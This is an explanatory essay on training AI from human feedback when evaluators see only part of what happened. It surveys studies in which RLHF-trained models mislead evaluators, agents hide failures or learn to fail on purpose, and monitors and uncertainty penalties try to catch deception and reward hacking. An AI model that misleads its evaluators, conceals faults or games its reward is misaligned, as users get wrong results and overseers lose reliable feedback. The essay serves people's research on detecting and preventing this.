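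The auditors must also see everything that matters to the label. Auditors who run the software may confirm that it works without noticing that it sends the user's files to a stranger. If the original evaluators missed this too, the audit will reverse none of their labels, and the developer will become more confident in labels that are wrong.

### Evaluators with too little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured how far evaluators' errors can change during training. People judged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after RLHF. In the first task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250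 questions, and people working without time limits established the correct answers.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers, and the other used a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | All judgements wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
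| Questions, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more correct. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval did not come from less effort. An audit of the original model would have underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often evaluators approved the trained model's wrong answers.

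It is less clear that ordinary training causes such a large change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given only a short piece of it. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that piece didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound right.

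Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues' measurements therefore still show that people can become much worse at judging a model's outputs after it is trained, but the size of the effect may reflect an unusual setup.

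### Feedback after the outcome

A developer can also ask for feedback later, once people know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested this with chatbots that gave shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, and another on judgements made after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. An AI model made all the judgements used for training.

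Two hundred people then tried to buy products with specific features, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see the features, so they had to ask one of the chatbots. They rated the service, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

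| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the chatbots equally good. More ratings of the same kind would only have made the developer more confident of this. The second ratings differ by more than a point, even though people who didn't buy anything had learned nothing new.

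Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, since the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulation can only reveal facts that it contains. In this experiment, a table listed every product's true features, but a developer who doesn't know whether a program has a security flaw can't simulate a customer finding out.

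### Building the audit into training

People are too slow to check the complete record behind every output. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI models instead. An ordinary evaluator scores the part of an agent's work that it sees, while a second model, the monitor, reads the complete record and looks for deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claims. The monitor is rewarded for valid accusations and penalized for false accusations or missed deception, and the agent loses points whenever the verifier confirms deception.

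Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, the agent's best strategy is to be honest. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to change which accusations score best. In experiments with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. Li and colleagues chose this approach partly because hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

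This tests whether a better-informed judge can make up for a poorly informed one, and the better-informed judge largely did. The result doesn't show that the original feedback contained the missing information. The monitor also has access only to the record of what the agent did, so it would miss any fact that never entered that record.

### Comparing evaluators with different help or training

AI suggestions could make human audits faster. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling videos took 23% less time on average when they started from AI-suggested labels, across 180 sessions. But if everyone starts from the same suggestion, they may share its mistakes, which would make their agreement misleading, as described above.

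People differ in how readily they accept such suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people review AI-generated labels for tables of emissions data. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's errors. However, more than half of the participants hadn't answered the attitude survey. A developer could measure the effect of suggestions directly by giving them to only some auditors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used this kind of design. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations without help, and others labelled them with AI suggestions in one of three formats.

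Comparing evaluators with experts may not reveal what the evaluators missed, because the two groups can disagree for reasons other than missing facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of how well people expressed empathy in conversation. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects. Recruiting more of them would not have removed this shared tendency. The study suggests that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while experts applied criteria from their training, so telling the crowdworkers more about the conversations might not have changed their ratings.

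An audit that replaces crowdworkers who have a partial view with experts who have a full view changes both who judges and what they see. Randomly assigning evaluators from the same population to a partial or full view would isolate the effect of the missing information. Experts could then judge the same pairs with the full view, which would show how much of the remaining difference comes from their training.

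## Whether the remaining ambiguity changes what a trained system does

A developer could reasonably skip a full-view audit if every reward function that fits the feedback would lead to the same behaviour. For example, adding 100 to every score does not change the behaviour. Other ambiguity may be harmless while a system behaves as it did when evaluators judged it, but become harmful once training changes its behaviour.

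### Three outcomes after training

In the example of an agent that installs software, the evaluators' choices fit a return of 10 − t for a success, −10 + 9t for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt, where t is unknown. If the developer is sure that every return lies between −10 and 10, t must be between 0 and 20/9 (about 2.2).

Suppose a share p of the agent's attempts succeed and the rest are hidden failures. The average return of an attempt is then

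p(10 − t) + (1 − p)(−10 + 9t) = 20p − 10 + (9 − 10p)t

When p is 0.9, the share that evaluators expect, t drops out. At other values, the return depends on t:

| Attempts that succeed | Average return if t = 0 | Average return if t = 20/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 70% | 4 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.9 |
| 30% | −4 | 9.3 |

Standard training can easily change the mix. It scores every apparent success at 8 and no attempt at 0, so an agent that used to leave difficult installations alone will learn to try them all, even if most end in hidden failure. If only 30% succeed, an attempt is worth anywhere from −4 to 9.3, compared with 0 for no attempt. The developer can't tell from the labels whether the new behaviour is an improvement. (With the true returns, where t = 0, it loses 4 per attempt.)

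The table also shows that attempting is no worse than not attempting, whatever t is, as long as at least half the attempts succeed. Hidden failures could therefore rise from 10% to 50% of attempts before the choice came into doubt. This limit is one reason to keep the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, although the penalty doesn't target hidden failures specifically.

### The worst case and the largest regret

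Suppose the developer must decide whether the agent should attempt installations that succeed 30% of the time. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest possible return is highest. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the return lost by not choosing the best option.

| Option | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | −4 | 4 |
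| Never attempt | 0 | 9.3 |

An agent following the worst-case rule never attempts, while one following minimax regret does. If the agent may decide at random, under minimax regret it attempts 70% of the time, which limits the regret to 2.8.

The worst-case rule does better here because t happens to be 0, but its choice depends on an arbitrary convention. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every return, so instead of setting the return for no attempt to 0, the developer could equally have set the return for a hidden failure to −10. Every difference between returns would stay the same, but the lowest return would become −10.7 for attempting and −20 for not attempting, so the rule would now choose to attempt. Regret would not change, because it depends only on differences. Anyone using the worst-case rule therefore needs a reason for treating one outcome's value as fixed.

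Both rules also prevent a worse mistake. Suppose the agent can decide whether an installation succeeds, and the developer trains it on just one set of returns that fits the labels, the set with t = 2.1. A hidden failure is then worth 8.9 and a success only 7.9, so the agent learns to fail on purpose. If t is actually 0, its regret is 20. Under either rule, the agent would succeed every time, with a return of at least 7.8 and a regret of at most 2.2.

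### Robust choice among all the rewards that fit

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning into a general method. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback and use it as if it were the true one.

Their method treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. The feasible set contains every reward function that meets all the constraints, so more feedback can only shrink it. In the installation example, where making no attempt is worth 0, the constraint is that 0.9 times the return of a success plus 0.1 times the return of a hidden failure equals 8.

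The developer also states what the reward function is for, and how large a loss each choice would cause under each reward function. When the purpose is to train a system, the loss is regret. The method picks the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli call that worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that purpose. In the example it is 4, or 2.8 if the agent may randomize. Uninformativeness measures how much harm the ambiguity could do, while the test from Skalse and colleagues shows only whether the ambiguity is harmless for a given use.

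Finding the best choice can be hard, so Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, has the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy, or way of behaving, is than another. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that the feasible set allows, then returns their midpoint, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Comparing attempts that succeed 30% of the time with no attempt gives M = 9.3 and m = −4, so the estimate is 2.7 with an error of up to 6.7. With only two policies, the sign of the midpoint also shows which one is the choice under minimax regret, because the midpoint is positive exactly when M is larger than −m.

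Lazzati and Metelli demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated person who valued three kinds of object along a road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have given an error as large as 1.64. Even the robust estimate did not establish which policy the person preferred, because the range included both positive and negative values.

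The algorithm comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is also within ε of the truth. Leaving aside constants and minor factors, the number of recorded runs it needs from each policy is at most

S × A × H⁵ × ln(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and ξ the margin by which at least one reward function satisfies all the constraints. Doubling H multiplies the bound by 32. The road had only 12 states, three actions and five steps, but with ε = 0.1 and ξ = 1 the formula still gives about 11 million runs, even without the factor for δ. The demonstration avoided this problem by using exact values, and far fewer runs may be enough in practice, but a language model has vastly more states than the road.

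The guarantee also requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set. A developer who wrongly assumes that evaluators saw everything would conclude that successes and hidden failures are both worth 8. The feasible set would then contain only one reward function, apart from the constant, and its uninformativeness would be zero. The method would recommend attempting the difficult installations because their calculated expected return would be 8, although their true return is −4. The range from −10 to 10 is also an assumption that does not come from the labels. Without a limit of this kind, t could be any number, and both options would have unlimited regret.

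### Accuracy and the quality of the trained system

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on new labels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of a system trained on the model's scores. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping different shares of the labels. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations.

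The experiments used two methods to train or steer a language model. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. The experiments measured how much true reward each method gained by following a copy, as a share of what it gained by following the true reward.

More accurate copies generally led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. But copies with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. With PPO, the system trained on the most accurate copy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as always coming second.

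The reward model's accuracy predicted PPO's results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, it was most predictive when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes a system further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to rank those correctly. A test set drawn from a system's typical answers before training may contain few high-scoring ones. Collecting more answers per prompt also made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same annotation budget.

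This experiment probably makes accuracy look more useful than it would be when evaluators share a blind spot. The copies differed because some labels were randomly flipped, and accuracy measured against the true reward would reveal those errors. In the installation example, accuracy measured against the evaluators' labels does not reveal the loss on difficult installations.

### A small pairwise error and a large loss

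*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a reward model can rank almost every pair of outputs correctly and still cause a large loss. The paper defines pairwise error as how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical outputs is better. If only one of the two rewards scores the outputs as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

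In a version of the proof with numbers added, a reward model gives its top score to 10% of outputs and zero to the rest. A tenth of the top group, or 1% of all outputs, is worthless, and each of the others in the group is worth V. The pairwise error is only 0.99%. A method that selects outputs by score can't distinguish the worthless ones from the others in the top group, and in the proof the worthless outputs are the ones the method tends to pick. It therefore loses at least V/10 on average, or 100 if V is 1,000, compared with a method that picks only valuable outputs.

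If only 0.1% of outputs are worthless, the pairwise error and the loss both fall by about a factor of ten, but raising V to 10,000 brings the loss back to 100. So when rewards have no upper limit, even a very small pairwise error can come with a large loss. If V had a fixed limit, the loss in this example would shrink along with the error.

Sriraman and Block also prove a positive result about win rate, the probability that a chosen output is better than one from the original system. Leaving aside constants, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of any other policy's by at most

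N × ε × ln(1/ε) + D

where ε is the pairwise error. D is large if the other policy relies on outputs that the original system rarely produces. The first term grows with N because a larger sample gives the method more chances to find an output that the reward model overrates. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.46 for N = 10 and 4.6 for N = 100. The second figure tells us nothing, because two win rates can't differ by more than 1.

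On noisy labels, ε can be far higher than you would expect from the accuracy. The earlier reward model was one point below its ceiling but disagreed with the majority on a quarter of the pairs. If the majority is right, ε is 0.25, and the first term already exceeds 1 at N = 3. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top-scoring 1/M of the N outputs. The first term becomes M × ε, so drawing more outputs no longer increases it.

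Best-of-N can make any kind of output at most N times as common, while PPO has no such built-in limit. If an agent always attempts the installation and 10% of its attempts are hidden failures, best-of-5 can raise that share to at most 50%, at which point attempting is still no worse than not attempting.

Sriraman and Block consider win rate a more natural goal than average reward, since comparisons never reveal numerical rewards. But win rate weights all losses equally, so a hidden failure that wipes a customer's disk counts the same as a slightly clumsy sentence. A developer worried about rare disasters needs to know about average reward, which pairwise error does not bound.

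### Penalties for uncertain rewards

Another approach is to lower a score when it seems uncertain, so that training has less reason to pursue it. The methods differ in which uncertainty they measure:

| Method | What it measures | Main source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | How far the scores of several reward models differ | Too little data |
| Bayesian output layer | How poorly the training data cover similar outputs | Too little data |
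| Predicted variance | The spread of values that best explains conflicting labels | Evaluators who differ or waver |
| Score margin | How close two outputs' scores are | Close calls, according to the model |

*RewardUQ* compared three kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian output layer. None was consistently best, and the size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison did not include training systems on the penalized scores.

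The study also describes how an ensemble would treat a constant difference between two models' scores as uncertainty, even though the difference is harmless. An extra term in the loss prevents this by keeping scores centred on zero.

Harmful ambiguity, by contrast, can produce no disagreement. Ordinary reward models trained on the installation labels all learn to score an apparent success at 8, so they don't disagree about hidden failures, and neither do the evaluators.

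### The assumption that disagreement tracks error

Such penalties assume that the expected error in a reward is at most f(σₘ, σₕ), where σₘ is the disagreement among models, σₕ is the disagreement among annotators, and f increases with both. Singha (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*.

For a hidden failure, both kinds of disagreement are zero, but the score is 8 and the true return is −10, an error of 18. The assumption can hold only if f is at least 18 when everyone agrees. Since f increases with disagreement, it would then be at least 18 everywhere. The assumption would be true, but low disagreement would no longer be a reason to trust a score.

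Some disagreement among the evaluators would not solve the problem. Suppose half of them are certain that an apparent success is real and value it at 10, while the others think it is 80% likely to be real and value it at 6. The average is still 8, and subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 6. But the evaluators see the same log whether the success is real or hides a failure, so the penalty lowers both scores equally. This reduces the agent's incentive to attempt the task without giving it a reason to succeed.

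Penalizing disagreement among evaluators could even encourage concealment. Suppose an honest report of a minor fault gets an average score of 9 with a standard deviation of 2, while a log that hides the fault gets an 8 from every evaluator. Without a penalty, the honest report ranks higher. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 7, so the log that hides the fault ranks higher.

### Two tests from 2026

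Singha tested a penalty that divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)

where λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. Simulated agents moved around a grid containing traps that appeared rewarding but were harmful. On the largest grid, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. With the penalty, the number fell to 274, a reduction of 93.6%.

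A smaller grid showed which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but applies no penalty | 13.5 |
| Penalty for disagreement among annotators only | 9 |
| Penalty for disagreement among models only | 4 |
| Penalty for both | about 0 |

The full method avoided the traps but accomplished little else. Its average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent.

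The three simulated annotators were designed to disagree about the traps. One gave ratings close to the true cost, another found the traps moderately attractive, and the third rated them erratically. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work when annotators disagree about the traps, but it does not test what happens when they all make the same mistake. Singha notes that models may all predict the same misleading reward and relies on annotator disagreement to catch such cases, which fails if the annotators agree too.

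Dividing by the uncertainty also makes the result depend on the arbitrary additive constant in rewards learned from comparisons. If action A has a value of 3 and a divisor of 2, and action B has a value and divisor of 1, A scores higher, 1.5 to 1. Adding 100 to both values makes B score higher, 101 to 51.5. When values are negative, dividing makes an uncertain action look better, since a divisor of 2 turns −10 into −5. Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems.

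Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, examined the assumption more directly. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, with an AI judge supplying the labels, and compared the models' average predictions with the judge's choices on 37,614 new comparisons. The predictions matched the judge's choices 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least, and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

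Disagreement therefore helped separate wrong predictions from right ones, with an AUC of 0.67, but most errors were outside the most disputed tenth of comparisons. The overall error rate was 24.3%, so that tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors.

The researchers then trained two language models to play a game in which one wrote answers meant to keep disagreement low and the other wrote alternatives meant to raise it. A comparison was flagged if its disagreement would have put it in the top tenth before this training. Training raised the share of flagged comparisons from 10.0% to 33.7%. In a smaller sample, the preference models reversed the judge's choice on 29.7% of flagged comparisons, which accounted for 49.2% of all reversals. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members may agree on the wrong answer. The judge also read the same answers as the preference models,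 so the test could not reveal facts missing from those answers.

### What penalties can still do

Defenders can reply that shared ignorance is only one source of error. Reward models also make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, and training tends to favor outputs that a reward model overrates. Separately trained models often make different mistakes there, so a penalty can steer a system away from them without new labels. The fall in accuracy from 92.0% to 59.4% supports this reply. *RewardUQ* cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

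A model can also avoid disagreement without ruining its answers. In the game, the model trained only to keep disagreement low did about as well as models trained to write preferred answers. The AI judge favoured it 54.9% of the time against one such model and 50.7% against another.

An ensemble might reveal even the ambiguity about hidden failures if its members learned from the evaluators' beliefs instead of treating each log as a complete record of what happened. Each member would then have to settle on a value of t, and members with different values would disagree. However, training could hide the ambiguity again. Suppose making no attempt has a return of 0 and developers train every member with the same slight penalty on squared returns. Every member will then assign about 8.8 to a success and 1.0 to a hidden failure. They would all rate a hidden failure above no attempt, although the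 true return of a hidden failure is −10.
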